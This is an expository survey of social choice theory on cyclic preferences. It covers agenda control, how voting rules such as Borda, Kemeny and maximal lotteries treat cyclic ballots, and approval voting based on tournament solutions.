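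A weaker version of the argument, which doesn't claim that cycles are impossible, is that choosing an option is irrational if you prefer another available one. Every choice the professor could make would then be irrational. Her defenders can reply with a less demanding rule. Under one that Gustafsson also discusses, she may not choose an option x if she prefers some available y both to x and to everything that x beats. This allows her to choose a, b or c, but not a with $20 less pay, because she prefers the original a both to that contract and to b, the only contract it beats. The rule is a tournament solution applied to one person's preferences.

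Pairwise preferences don't always settle larger choices even when they are transitive. Bar-Hillel and Margalit illustrate this with an example by the statistician Colin Blyth, in which three runners can finish in only three orders:

| Finishing order | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 25 per cent |
| b, a, c | 35 per cent |
| c, a, b | 40 per cent |

In one example, runner a finishes ahead of b 65 per cent of the time and ahead of c 60 per cent of the time, and b finishes ahead of c 60 per cent of the time. A bettor should therefore rank them a, b, c for races between two runners. But if all three run together and only first place counts, her best choice is c, who wins 40 per cent of the time, and her worst is a.

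The professor's choices are harder to justify than the bettor's. Suppose she takes b from the three contracts, and the dean then withdraws c. She now switches to a, although she had already rejected c and its withdrawal changes nothing about a or b. The bettor would also switch from c to a if b dropped out, but she has a good reason, because b's absence changes the other runners' chances of winning.

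### Can a group be irrational?

A group vote can be cyclic even when every member has a ranking, and it is then less clear whom we could call irrational. The economist James Buchanan argued in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) that it makes no sense to call a group rational or irrational unless we think of it as a being separate from its members. In his view, only the members have preferences, and a majority cycle is just a result of the procedure they use. He saw an advantage in such cycles, because they prevent one majority from imposing its choice permanently. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a later chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, again treats the individual as the only real decision-maker.

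Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that "societies can hardly be said to have preferences at all". They also cite a 1970 article in which Fishburn argued that we shouldn't generally require group choices to be transitive, because this requirement conflicts with majority rule. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward adds that a majority cycle doesn't seem irrational when every member is consistent and the voting rule is fair.

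However, a group can lose money in the same way as the professor. Suppose three directors rank three suppliers abc, bca and cab, and their company currently uses a. A broker charges the company $1,000 for each change of supplier. If the fee doesn't alter anyone's preferences, a majority votes to switch to c, then to b, and then back to a. Each director voted for two of the three changes, but the company has the same supplier as before and $3,000 less. All three directors would have preferred to do nothing, so we can call this a failure without believing that the company has a mind.

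Veit notes that treating a company as one rational agent is often useful. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think the relevant question is whose interests the decision serves. If a board cares only about the company's finances, or a panel of doctors only about a patient's health, the group has one goal and perhaps ought to be as consistent as an individual. A ruler who wants to give his subjects what they would have chosen together is one person, but he has as much reason to use majority rule as they do. By this standard, a cycle is more troubling in a board with a single goal than in a party whose members want different things. But a party that also makes binding agreements can still lose from a cycle, as the company did.

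### Who sets the order of votes

A cycle also gives power to whoever decides the order in which a group votes. Suppose three members have the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the chair first puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. The chair can get any of the three:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b against c | b | b against a | a |
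| a against c | c | c against b | b |
| a against b | a | a against c | c |

If members consider each vote separately, the chair can get her favourite chosen by saving it for last. If they think ahead, she instead saves for last the option that her favourite would beat. To get a, for instance, she puts a against c first, then the winner against b. Members know that a would beat b and c would lose to b, so the first vote is in effect a choice between a and b, and a majority prefers a.

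With more options, a chair can even lead the group to a result that every voter likes less than the starting point. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies and three voters, whose rankings from best to worst are zwxy, xyzw and yzwx. The policy in force is z, and the chair's ranking is wxyz. A majority prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x. If voters consider each proposal separately, the chair can propose y, then x, then w, and win every vote by 2 to 1. She then gets her favourite, w, although all three voters prefer z to it.

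McKelvey proved that cycles can give a chair this kind of power over almost any outcome. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, considers majority voting over policies that can vary continuously on several dimensions, such as taxes and spending. The theorem requires that:

- each voter's preferences can be represented by a continuous utility function, and
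- no two voters have the same preferences throughout any small region of the space.

Under these conditions, majority cycles generally extend to almost the whole space. A series of majority votes can therefore lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative. Cycles cover less of the space only if extremely restrictive conditions hold at the boundary of the set of policies in the cycle. Similar results hold for any voting rule that lets exactly one camp impose its choice whenever voters split into two camps.

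The theorem applies best to a legislature that can keep amending a budget. In an election with a few fixed candidates, nobody can introduce the intermediate options that such a path needs.

Voters who think ahead make the chair's task harder, but they don't always stop her. In the example with four policies, if the chair must announce all her proposals in advance, the best she can get is x. Ali and colleagues show that she does better if she can choose each proposal after seeing the last result. Suppose there are three rounds and she first proposes y. The voters know that adopting y will eventually lead to w, while keeping z will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so they adopt y, and the chair eventually gets w.

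This works in general, given enough rounds, if every policy except the chair's favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. The condition almost always holds in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions. The chair also needs a deadline. Earlier studies found that she has much less power if voters can reconsider indefinitely.

### Repairing a cycle or keeping it

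When people notice a cycle in their own preferences, they often want to remove it. Edward reports that the mathematician Leonard Savage felt much the same discomfort about cyclic preferences as about contradictory beliefs. If a voter feels as Savage did, a voting model can treat her cycle as a mistake and replace it with a ranking, ideally one she chooses.

If a voter has considered her cyclic preference and stands by it, any ranking would misreport her preference on at least one pair. A ranking would also misreport a group's cyclic vote. For example, if three members rank the options abc, bca and cab, replacing their cyclic ballot with abc would overrule the two who prefer c to a. A model meant to represent reasoned or collective cycles therefore has to accept cyclic ballots as they are.

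## What a ballot may contain, and which voting rules still work

An election that accepts cyclic ballots requires more decisions than an ordinary one. The organisers must decide whether to repair cyclic ballots or keep them as they are, whether voters must compare every pair of candidates or may skip some, and whether the count should produce a ranking, a tournament or only a winner. These choices limit which voting rules they can use.

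### Repairing a cyclic ballot

The obvious repair is to replace the ballot with the nearest ranking, but voter 5 from the first section, who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, has three equally near ones. Because the other four voters are tied between a and b, the choice among these rankings can decide the election:

| Voter 5's ballot | Condorcet winner | Borda scores of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
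| Kept as it is | a | 6, 7, 2 |
| Replaced with abc | a | 7, 7, 1 |
| Replaced with bca | b | 5, 8, 2 |
| Replaced with cab | a | 6, 6, 3 |

Counting each of the three rankings as a third of a vote would treat the candidates alike but weaken her preferences. Two rankings put a above b and one puts b above a, so she would add only a third of a vote to a's margin over b instead of a whole one.

Condorcet had a less arbitrary way to repair a cycle of majorities among three candidates, which was to reverse the narrowest majority. This gives the same ranking as Kemeny's rule (Monjardet 2005, *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*). But a single ballot shows only which candidate the voter prefers in each pair, so the organisers would have to ask voter 5 which of her three preferences is the weakest. For a group vote, they could use the members' margins, although these are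 all equal if the members' rankings are abc, bca and cab.

Another approach is to delete cycles instead of breaking them. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) treats any set of pairwise votes that forms a cycle as a tie, including a vote for a over b and a vote for b over a. It removes such sets from the pooled votes until no cycle is left. The five voters in the example cast 15 pairwise votes. Removing as many as possible takes out nine and leaves two for a over c and four for b over c. Candidate c therefore comes last, and the method does not rank a and b against each other.

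Atkinson and colleagues show that removing as few votes as possible can give contradictory results, though it might seem more respectful of the voters. In the five-voter example, we can remove eight votes and be left with the ranking abc, or remove a different eight and be left with bac. Removing as many as possible never produces such a conflict.

### Counting positions and counting pairs

If the organisers keep cyclic ballots, they can't use rules that depend on positions. Plurality voting elects the candidate with the most first places. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest and moves each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. Voter 5's ballot has no first place, so neither rule can count it. If she preferred a fourth candidate d to the other three, both rules could count her ballot at the start, but if instant runoff eliminated d, she would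 have no next choice.

Rules that award points by position have the same problem, except for Borda's rule. Barberà and Bossert (2021) point out in *Opinion Aggregation* that Borda's rule still works because we can calculate its scores from pairwise comparisons alone.

Many other rules also need only pairwise comparisons. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) defines a margin matrix rule as one whose result depends only on the pairwise margins. Borda's, Copeland's, Kemeny's and Tideman's rules are all margin matrix rules, and a cyclic ballot contributes to the margins like any other ballot.

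A rule of this kind treats voter 5's ballot the same as three ballots with the rankings abc, bca and cab, each counted in full. Together, those three ballots add 1 to each of the same margins as hers does. Their rankings are the three nearest to her ballot, and are also the ones in Condorcet's paradox.

The same is true of any set of cyclic ballots, because some set of rankings always has the same margins. The margins are all even if the number of ballots is even, and all odd if it is odd. To build these rankings, we start with no voters if the margins are even, or one voter if they are odd, and then add pairs of voters from McGarvey's construction. Each pair changes one margin by 2. A margin rule designed for rankings therefore also gives a result for every set of cyclic ballots.

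Organisers who like instant runoff can keep its rounds of elimination but use Borda scores instead of first-place votes. Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score and then recalculates the scores, while Nanson's eliminates everyone whose score is average or below. Neither can eliminate a Condorcet winner, whose Borda score is always above average because all its margins are positive. In the five-voter example, c has a score of 2 and is the only candidate below the average of 5, so both rules eliminate c first, and a then beats b by 3 to 2. Goto and Nakada mention that Marquette, Michigan, once used a rule of this kind in municipal elections but repealed it in 1933 because the count was too complex.

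### How Borda scores cancel cycles

As the first section showed, voter 5's ballot has no effect on the order of the Borda scores. Zwicker's *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (1991) explains such cases by splitting the margins into a cyclic part and a part that depends only on Borda scores, much as an earlier section split the results of three tennis players.

Let $m_{ab}$ be the margin of a over b, and let $B_a$ be the Borda score of a. Zwicker calls the sum of the margins around the cycle the spin:

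$$s = m_{ab} + m_{bc} + m_{ca}$$

With three candidates, a's wins minus its losses come to $m_{ab} - m_{ca}$, and b's come to $m_{bc} - m_{ab}$. The difference between these two numbers is $3m_{ab} - s$. It also equals $2(B_a - B_b)$, since each extra win means one loss fewer. Therefore

$$m_{ab} = \frac{s}{3} + \frac{2}{3}(B_a - B_b)$$

and the same formula holds for the other two pairs. The first term is the cyclic part, which is the same for every link. In the five-voter example, the spin is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 and b's Borda score is one higher than a's, so the formula gives a margin of 5/3 − 2/3 = 1 for a over b.

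| Ballots | Spin | Points added for a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| bca | 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| cab | 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| All three together | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Voter 5's cycle | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Even a single ranking has a cyclic part, but the differences in its Borda scores outweigh it. The three rankings not in the table have a spin of −1. In Condorcet's paradox, the differences in Borda scores cancel out and the spins add up, leaving only a cycle.

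The formula also shows when a pooled cycle appears. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a exactly when the spin is more than twice each of $B_b - B_a$, $B_c - B_b$ and $B_a - B_c$. In the example, the largest of these differences is 4, so the spin would have to exceed 8. Two more voters with voter 5's ballot would raise the spin to 11. The majorities would then form a cycle, with margins of 3 for a over b, 7 for b over c and 1 for c over a. But b would still have the highest Borda score, with 9 against 8 for a and 4 for c.

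There are reasons to want Borda's rule to cancel cycles. A cycle on its own gives no reason to favour any of its three candidates, because each beats one of the others and loses to the other. If the cycle is a mistake, cancelling it limits the mistake's effect on the result. If it is the vote of a group whose members rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, their votes would have cancelled out under Borda's rule even if they had voted separately.

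But voter 5 does prefer a to b, and the other four voters split evenly between the two. If c withdrew, Borda's rule would elect a by 3 to 2. With c in the race, her preference for a over b no longer helps a, because her preferences about c offset it. This happens even though all five voters prefer b to c and c has no real chance of winning. It is hard to justify if she has thought about her preferences and stands by them.

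### A cycle that every voter shares

If voters may submit cyclic ballots, no voting rule can always produce a ranking that respects unanimous preferences. Suppose all voters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The ranking would have to put a above b, b above c, and c above a, which is a cycle. Whichever of the three candidates wins, every voter prefers another one.

Arrow's theorem from the first section needs more assumptions, because it applies to voters who submit rankings. Only a dictatorship then meets the theorem's other conditions. When ballots can be cyclic, even a dictatorship doesn't always produce a ranking, because the dictator's own preferences may be cyclic.

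Letting the result leave some pairs of candidates unranked doesn't help either. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) points out that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to preferences with such gaps. For instance, a rule could put one candidate above another only if all the voters do. When the ballots are rankings, this rule never produces a cycle, though Monjardet notes that it often leaves too much undecided. But if all the voters share a cycle, the rule reproduces it.

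Monjardet also gives a short proof of a theorem by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud that implies Arrow's theorem. Guilbaud considered voting rules defined by a list of winning groups. Such a rule ranks x above y if the voters who prefer x to y form a winning group, and a winning group still wins if more voters join it. Under majority rule, for example, the winning groups are those with more than half of the voters.

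Exactly one side must win whenever the voters split into two camps if the result is always to be a tournament. When the ballots are rankings, any three winning groups must also share a member to rule out cycles. A cycle would then require the shared member to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which a ranking doesn't allow. If three winning groups have no member in common, we can give the voters rankings that produce a cycle.

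Together, these requirements leave only dictatorships:

1. The members that two winning groups have in common must themselves form a winning group. Otherwise everyone else would form a winning group, and the three groups would have no member in common.
2. Suppose the smallest winning group had more than one member, and pick one of them. Either she wins alone or everyone else wins without her.
3. If she wins alone, there is a smaller winning group. If everyone else wins without her, step 1 says that the rest of the smallest group also wins, which is again a smaller winning group.
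4. The smallest winning group therefore has just one member, who decides every pair.

Cyclic ballots undermine the argument about the common member, because she may have all three preferences herself.

### Asking for a tournament or only a winner

The organisers can avoid these impossibility results by not requiring a ranking. Monjardet's *An Axiomatic Theory of Tournament Aggregation* (1978) generalises Arrow's theorem to voters who each submit a tournament, as people do when they compare options in pairs, and relates the theorem to conditions on ballots such as single-peakedness. Permitting more kinds of ballot leaves fewer rules that avoid cycles. We can either fix the permitted ballots and look for suitable rules, or fix the rule and ask which ballots to permit.

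If the result may be any tournament, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Livson and Prokopenko note this for rankings, and with an odd number of voters, at least three, it is just as easy to check for cyclic ballots:

- Every set of ballots gives a winner for each pair, so the result is always a tournament.
- If all voters prefer x to y, so does the majority.
- The result for x and y depends only on how voters compare x with y.
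- No voter is a dictator, because the others can outvote her.

The majority tournament is also the one with the smallest total distance from the ballots. This is because siding with the majority on each pair leaves the fewest voters in disagreement, and the result for one pair does not restrict the others. Hudry, Leclerc and colleagues (2004), in *Médianes métriques et latticielles*, prove a more general version for ballots that may contain any pairwise preferences. They contrast this with the much harder problem of finding the closest ranking.

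A tournament may leave the organisers without a clear winner, so they may want to ask for something else. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) compares two requirements, that the result be a ranking or only that some candidate beat all the others. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* (2019), also consider results that name a winner and leave the other candidates uncompared. In each case, we can choose the permitted result that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots:

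| Required result | Rule | Result for the five voters |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | Kemeny's | abc |
| Any tournament | Majority on each pair | abc |
| A tournament in which one candidate beats all the others | Tideman's | a wins |
| Only a winner | Borda's | b wins |

Terzopoulou and Endriss establish the first and last rows for voters who submit rankings, but the calculation is the same for cyclic ballots. Naming a as the winner means only that a is better than b and c. Voters agree with these two judgments six times, which is a's Borda score. Candidate b's score is seven, so b wins if the result only has to name a winner. If the result must also compare the two losers, a gains five agreements because all five voters prefer b to c, while b gains only three from the voters who prefer a to c. Candidate a then wins by 11 to 10.

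### Counting opinions instead of voters

Barberà and Bossert go further by treating each pairwise preference as a separate opinion and counting how often each one occurs, without tracking who holds it. The collective result must be transitive, but the opinions don't have to be transitive or complete, and one person may even hold opposite opinions about the same pair.

They prove that Borda's rule is the only possible method under two further conditions. The less important one is roughly that a candidate who gains a win should rise in the result. The other lets us cancel opinions, either by deleting "x over y" together with "y over x", or by replacing "x over y" and "y over z" with the single opinion "x over z".

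Voter 5's three opinions then cancel out, because her preferences for a over b and b over c become a single preference for a over c, which is the opposite of her preference for c over a. The condition doesn't require anyone's opinions to be transitive, but it counts them as if they were. Someone with a considered cyclic preference denies that preferring a to b and b to c amounts to preferring a to c, so she has a good reason to reject the condition. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument for Borda's rule when cycles come from mistakes than when they are considered.

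Barberà and Bossert also characterise majority rule, which needs no such cancellation because it decides each pair separately. Their conditions are close to those in May's 1952 theorem, and the result may be cyclic. Unlike Condorcet, they are reluctant to discount voters with intransitive preferences. They point out that such preferences can come from limits of perception and don't necessarily show that a voter's views are incoherent.

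### Ballots with gaps

If voters may skip comparisons, the organisers have to decide what a missing answer means. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (2009) considers two readings of a ballot that leaves out both candidates in a pair. The voter may have expressed no view about them, or she may consider them equally good. The choice of reading makes no difference to a rule based on margins, because a tie gives each side half a vote and leaves the margin unchanged.

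When ballots have gaps, Borda scores should count losses as well as wins. Barberà and Bossert give an example with one opinion for x over z, one for y over z and two for z over y. Candidates x and y have one win each, but y also has two losses and x has none. It makes sense to put x ahead, so they define the Borda score as wins minus losses. On complete ballots, this gives the same order as counting wins.

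But even wins minus losses can miss a difference in quality between candidates who face different opponents. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* describes nine judges and four options. Three judges prefer option 1 to option 2, another three consider 1 and 3 equal, and the last three consider 2 and 4 equal. Nobody has compared 3 with 4, and neither has any wins or losses. Option 3 still seems plausibly better, since it matched a stronger opponent, and the least-squares scores mentioned earlier would put it above 4. This inference is reasonable if quality is a single scale, but cyclic preferences are a reason to doubt that it is.

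Terzopoulou and Endriss allow voters to leave any pair of options uncompared. In their example, someone prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends, but can't compare the New York Times app with Gmail. Her ballot isn't transitive, because it doesn't rank the New York Times app above Gmail, but it is acyclic, as their model requires.

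One question is how much weight each comparison on a short ballot should have. Suppose one teacher ranks three of 20 essays, which makes three comparisons, and another ranks all 20, which makes 190. If every comparison has the same weight, the second teacher has about 63 times as much total influence as the first. If every teacher has the same total weight, each of the first teacher's comparisons counts about 63 times as much as each of the second's.

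A weak form of majority rule says that when nobody has compared two candidates with any other candidate, the majority's choice between them should prevail. This requires every comparison to have the same weight. If comparisons on some ballots had 10 per cent more weight, 20 voters with such ballots could outvote 21 others, since 20 × 1.1 = 22. Even a smaller difference in weight would cause the same problem in a large enough electorate.

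A different principle requires every ballot to have the same total weight. Suppose several voters each compare only one pair, the pairs are all different, and the voters' preferences don't conflict. They could agree to each submit the whole group's comparisons. Terzopoulou and Endriss think such a pact shouldn't change the result. If ten voters make this pact, each comparison appears on ten ballots instead of one, so it must have a tenth of its original weight on each. In general, the weight of a comparison must be inversely proportional to the number of comparisons on the ballot.

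No system of weights can satisfy both principles, and none can make every pact harmless if the ballots differ in length. Suppose one voter compares a single pair and another compares two pairs. If each submits all three comparisons, the comparison from the shorter ballot appears twice, each time with a third of its original weight. Its total weight falls to two thirds of what it was, which is enough to turn a tie on that pair into a defeat.

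If the votes are evidence about quality, it is better to weight every comparison equally, since a judge who skips most of the essays provides less evidence. But weighting every ballot equally makes more sense if voters are entitled to equal influence. Both systems would also work with cyclic ballots, because the weight depends only on how many comparisons a ballot contains. For example, three voters might submit only a over b, only b over c, and only c over a. If they all agreed to submit voter 5's ballot instead, giving each comparison a third of its original weight would leave the totals unchanged.

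### Choosing the winner by lottery

When majorities form a cycle, the organisers can also let chance decide. In 1965 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the rule now known as maximal lotteries. It gives each candidate a probability of winning, so that no rival would have a positive average margin over the randomly drawn winner. Such a lottery always exists, depends only on the margins, and elects a Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one.

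For a cycle of three, we can work out the probabilities by hand. Let a beat b by $x$ votes, b beat c by $y$, and c beat a by $z$, and let $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ be their chances of winning. The lottery must break even against each candidate:

$$p_c z = p_b x, \qquad p_a x = p_c y, \qquad p_b y = p_a z$$

The first equation is for a, who loses to c by $z$ and beats b by $x$, and the other two are for b and c. The solution is

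$$p_a : p_b : p_c = y : z : x$$

Each candidate's chance is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24, and c beats a by 10. The lottery elects candidate a with a probability of 60 per cent, b with 25 per cent and c with 15 per cent, although Condorcet's method and Borda's rule both elect b. Because b's margin over c is four times a's margin over b, the lottery must choose a four times as often as c to break even against b.

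Cyclic ballots remove one of the lottery's advantages. When all voters submit rankings, the lottery never elects a candidate if everyone prefers some other candidate. If everyone prefers b to c, then anyone who prefers c to a must also prefer b to a, so b does at least as well as c against every other rival, and the lottery gives c no chance of winning. This reasoning fails with cyclic ballots. In the example with two extra copies of voter 5's ballot, the margins are 3, 7 and 1, and the chances of winning are 64 per cent for a, 9 per cent for b and 27 per cent for c. All seven voters prefer b to c, yet c is three times as likely to win as b.

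Organisers who don't want a random winner can use the lottery only to make a shortlist. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the lottery to compare AI agents on particular tasks, and treats every agent with a positive probability of being drawn as one of the best. But if all voters share the cycle from a to b to c and back to a, the shortlist contains all three candidates. If the winner is then drawn from the shortlist with equal chances, every voter will still prefer another candidate.

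## Letting each cyclic ballot approve a set of candidates

In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. *Approval voting and Shapley ranking* (Dehez and Ginsburgh, 2019) reports that the American Mathematical Society has used it and that Fargo, North Dakota, switched to it from plurality voting. A voter with a ranking can draw a line anywhere in it and approve everyone above the line. A voter with cyclic preferences may have no place to draw such a line. If she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, then whichever one or two of them she approves, she prefers someone she left out to someone she approved.

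Yang proposes to work out the approvals for her:

1. Each voter submits a tournament, so she only has to compare the candidates in pairs.
2. A tournament solution picks the best candidates from her tournament, and these count as approved.
3. The candidate with the most approvals wins.

The same tournament solution applies to every ballot. Voters needn't know how it works, because a computer or the organisers can do the second step for them.

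### Three tournament solutions

Yang studies three solutions, which differ only when no candidate on the ballot beats all the others.

- The Copeland set contains the candidates with the highest Copeland score.
- The top cycle is the smallest set of candidates who all beat everyone outside it.
- The uncovered set leaves out any candidate whom another one covers. Candidate x covers y if x beats y and also beats everyone y beats.

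The uncovered set is also the rule with which the professor could defend her choice among three contracts.

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, also define two of the solutions by chains of wins. A candidate is in the top cycle if a chain of wins leads from it to every other candidate, and in the uncovered set if a chain of at most two wins does. Take a ballot from Yang's paper on which a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a:

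| Candidate | Beats | Copeland score | Wins needed to reach everyone | Copeland set | Uncovered set | Top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| b | c, d | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| c | a, d | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| d | a | 1 | 3 | no | no | yes |

The shortest chain of wins from candidate d to c has three steps, in which d beats a, a beats b, and b beats c. Candidate d is outside the uncovered set because c beats d and beats a, the only candidate d beats.

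In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein describe a quick way to find the top cycle by hand. The method starts with the Copeland set, here b and c, and keeps adding any candidate who beats a member. Candidate a beats b, so a joins, and d beats a, so d joins too.

The Copeland set lies inside the uncovered set, because a candidate who covers another has a higher Copeland score. The uncovered set lies inside the top cycle, because every member of the top cycle covers everyone outside it.

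A voter may want to know why the computer approved a candidate on her behalf. Contet and colleagues look for the fewest pairwise results that prove a candidate belongs in the chosen set, whatever the other results are. For the top cycle and the uncovered set, that number is always one less than the number of candidates. On Yang's ballot, for instance, c over a, c over d and a over b prove that c is in the uncovered set. For the Copeland set, the number can be much larger, up to 171 with 20 candidates.

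### Would a cyclic voter choose this way herself?

Tournament solutions usually apply to majority results, so they may not describe what one person would approve. But Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, suggests using the uncovered set or the Copeland winners when one person compares options on several criteria and needs a set of the best ones rather than a ranking.

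The case for using the top cycle to represent a person's choices is stronger. In *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, Ehlers and Sprumont (2008) propose a modest consistency standard that allows cyclic choices. If someone selects x and rejects y from one set, she must not select y and reject x from another. They show that anyone who meets this standard and a few other simple axioms must choose, from every set, the top cycle of some fixed tournament restricted to that set.

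On Yang's ballot, the other two solutions violate the standard. The Copeland set selects b and rejects a from all four candidates, but selects a and rejects b when only those two are available. The uncovered set selects a and rejects d from all four, but selects d and rejects a from just those two. The top cycle can't reverse a choice this way, because it selects x and rejects y only if x beats y.

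### Consistency

Suppose two districts vote separately and candidate a wins in both, perhaps in a tie. A voting method is consistent if a must also win when all the ballots are counted together. Yang's method is consistent whichever tournament solution it uses, because a candidate's total is the sum of its approvals in the two districts. If no candidate has more approvals than a in either district, none can have more overall.

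Pooling the ballots pair by pair doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two voters in one district both prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, while three voters in another have the rankings bac, bac and abc. The first district has a three-way tie, and b wins the second by beating both rivals. Together, though, the five voters prefer a to each rival by 3 to 2, so a wins. Under Yang's method, b wins with 4 approvals, against 3 for a and 2 for c.

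### Monotonicity

A voting rule is monotonic if a winner still wins after some voters change their minds in the winner's favour and change nothing else. All three tournament solutions are monotonic on a single ballot, since a candidate they approve stays approved after getting stronger. But this doesn't guarantee that the election as a whole is monotonic, because the same change may also give a rival new approvals.

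Yang therefore introduces two further conditions on the tournament solution:

- If a candidate who already has the ballot's approval gets stronger, that candidate keeps it and nobody else gains it.
- If a candidate without the ballot's approval gets stronger, nobody else gains approval unless that candidate does too.

If both conditions hold, a voter who moves a candidate up can't give a rival a new approval without also giving that candidate one. Yang proves that, provided the solution approves only the Condorcet winner of any ballot that has one, the method is monotonic exactly when both conditions hold.

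The top cycle meets both. If a member gets stronger, the old top cycle still beats everyone outside it, so the new one can't contain anyone else. If an outsider gets stronger but still loses to every member, the top cycle stays the same. If the outsider now beats a member, a chain of wins leads from the outsider through that member to everyone else, so the outsider joins the top cycle.

The Copeland set breaks the second condition. Suppose ten voters rank the candidates. Four put a first, three put b first, and three have the ranking dbca. Candidate a wins with 4 approvals, against 3 each for b and d. The three voters with the ranking dbca then change only their preference between a and d, so that they now prefer a. On their new ballots, b and d each have a Copeland score of 2, while a and c each have 1, so these voters now approve both b and d. This change in a's favor makes a lose to b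 by 6 approvals to 4.

The uncovered set can violate the condition when there are five candidates. Let c beat d, d beat e, and e beat c, and let all three beat a. Candidate b beats a and e but loses to c and d. The ballot doesn't approve b, because d covers b. If the voter switches to preferring a to d, then b beats a candidate who beats d, so d no longer covers b. But c still covers a, since c beats both a and d. The ballot therefore now approves b but still doesn't approve a.

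### Pareto optimality

Yang's version of the Pareto criterion requires that if every voter prefers *a* to *b*, *b* can't win unless *a* also wins. The top cycle meets this criterion. If a ballot approves *b*, a chain of wins leads from *b* to every other candidate. Since *a* beats *b* on that ballot, *a* has such a chain too, so every ballot that approves *b* also approves *a*, and *a* gets at least as many approvals as *b*.

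The other two solutions fail in an election where a single voter submits the four-candidate ballot. Under the Copeland set, b and c win and a loses, although the voter prefers a to b. Under the uncovered set, a, b and c win and d loses, although she prefers d to a.

More selective solutions can't avoid this failure. In a one-voter election, Yang's criterion requires the ballot to approve anyone who beats an approved candidate, so nobody outside the approved set can beat anybody inside it. The top cycle is the smallest such set, so every solution that meets the criterion must approve all of it. Brandt and colleagues note that the top cycle tends to be large. If a coin toss decided every pair, the top cycle would contain all the candidates 25 per cent of the time with three candidates, 53 per cent with five, and more than 99.9 per cent with 20.

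When voters have rankings and we pool them first, the comparison between the solutions reverses. Brandt and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which a candidate never wins if everyone prefers some other candidate. The uncovered set meets this criterion because if every voter ranks x above y, anyone who prefers y to a third candidate also prefers x to that candidate. So x beats everyone y beats, and therefore covers y. The top cycle fails the criterion in the agenda example, where majority votes led from z to y, x and finally w. Everyone there prefers z to w, which completes a cycle, so the top cycle contains all four policies, including w.

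No rule can meet the stricter criterion when all voters share a cycle, so Heitzig proposes a compromise. If everyone prefers x to y, then y must not win unless a chain of unanimous preferences leads from y back to x.

Approval by the top cycle fails even this test. Suppose there are two voters:

| | a or b | a or c | a or d | b or c | b or d | c or d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | a | d | b | d | c |
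| Voter 2 | a | c | a | c | b | d |

The voters agree only that a is better than b, so they don't unanimously prefer b to anyone. But the top cycle on each ballot contains all four candidates, so b ties with a and the other two.

### Approving first or pooling first

Yang also describes the opposite order of operations, in which we first pool the ballots into one majority tournament and then apply the tournament solution to that. The two orders can elect different candidates. Suppose seven voters submit these ballots:

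| Ballots | Approved candidates | a or b | b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with abc | a | a | b |
| Two with cba | c | b | c |
| One with bac | b | b | b |
| One with b over a, a over c, c over b | a, b, c | b | c |
| Total | a 4, c 3, b 2 | b, 4–3 | b, 4–3 |

If each ballot first approves the candidates in its top cycle, a wins and b comes last, but if we pool the ballots first, b beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner. Replacing the top cycle with the uncovered set or the Copeland set gives the same results, because all three solutions select the same candidates on three-candidate ballots.

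Much of the difference arises because approvals don't record a voter's preferences among the candidates they approve, or among those they don't. Five of the seven voters don't approve b, but only three prefer a to b and only three prefer c to b. The cyclic voter approves every candidate, so that ballot doesn't change their order by approvals, but in the pooled comparison it breaks a 3–3 tie between a and b in b's favor.

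For ballots from individual people, it is better to pool the comparisons before approving candidates. Each comparison is information about the voter's preferences, and approving first discards most of the comparisons before anyone counts them. The same applies to expert predictions, where each comparison is evidence about a match.

Pooling first can also lose information if the count keeps only the winner of each pair. In *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?*, Nurmi (2014) gives an example with 11 people who prefer x to y by 9 to 2, y to z by 9 to 2, and z to x by 6 to 5. The rankings xyz, yzx and zxy tie as the nearest to the majority tournament. But xyz disagrees with the individual ballots on only 10 pairwise comparisons, while every other ranking disagrees on at least 16. Nurmi argues for starting from individual tournaments because combining them into a majority tournament is already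 one stage of aggregation.

Approving first makes more sense for group votes. A group's ballot is the result of a small election among its members, and applying a tournament solution to majority results is the usual way to find an election's winners. Each candidate's approval total is then the number of groups that candidate has won. Yang also thinks this order suits groups, and mentions that each group could choose its own tournament solution.

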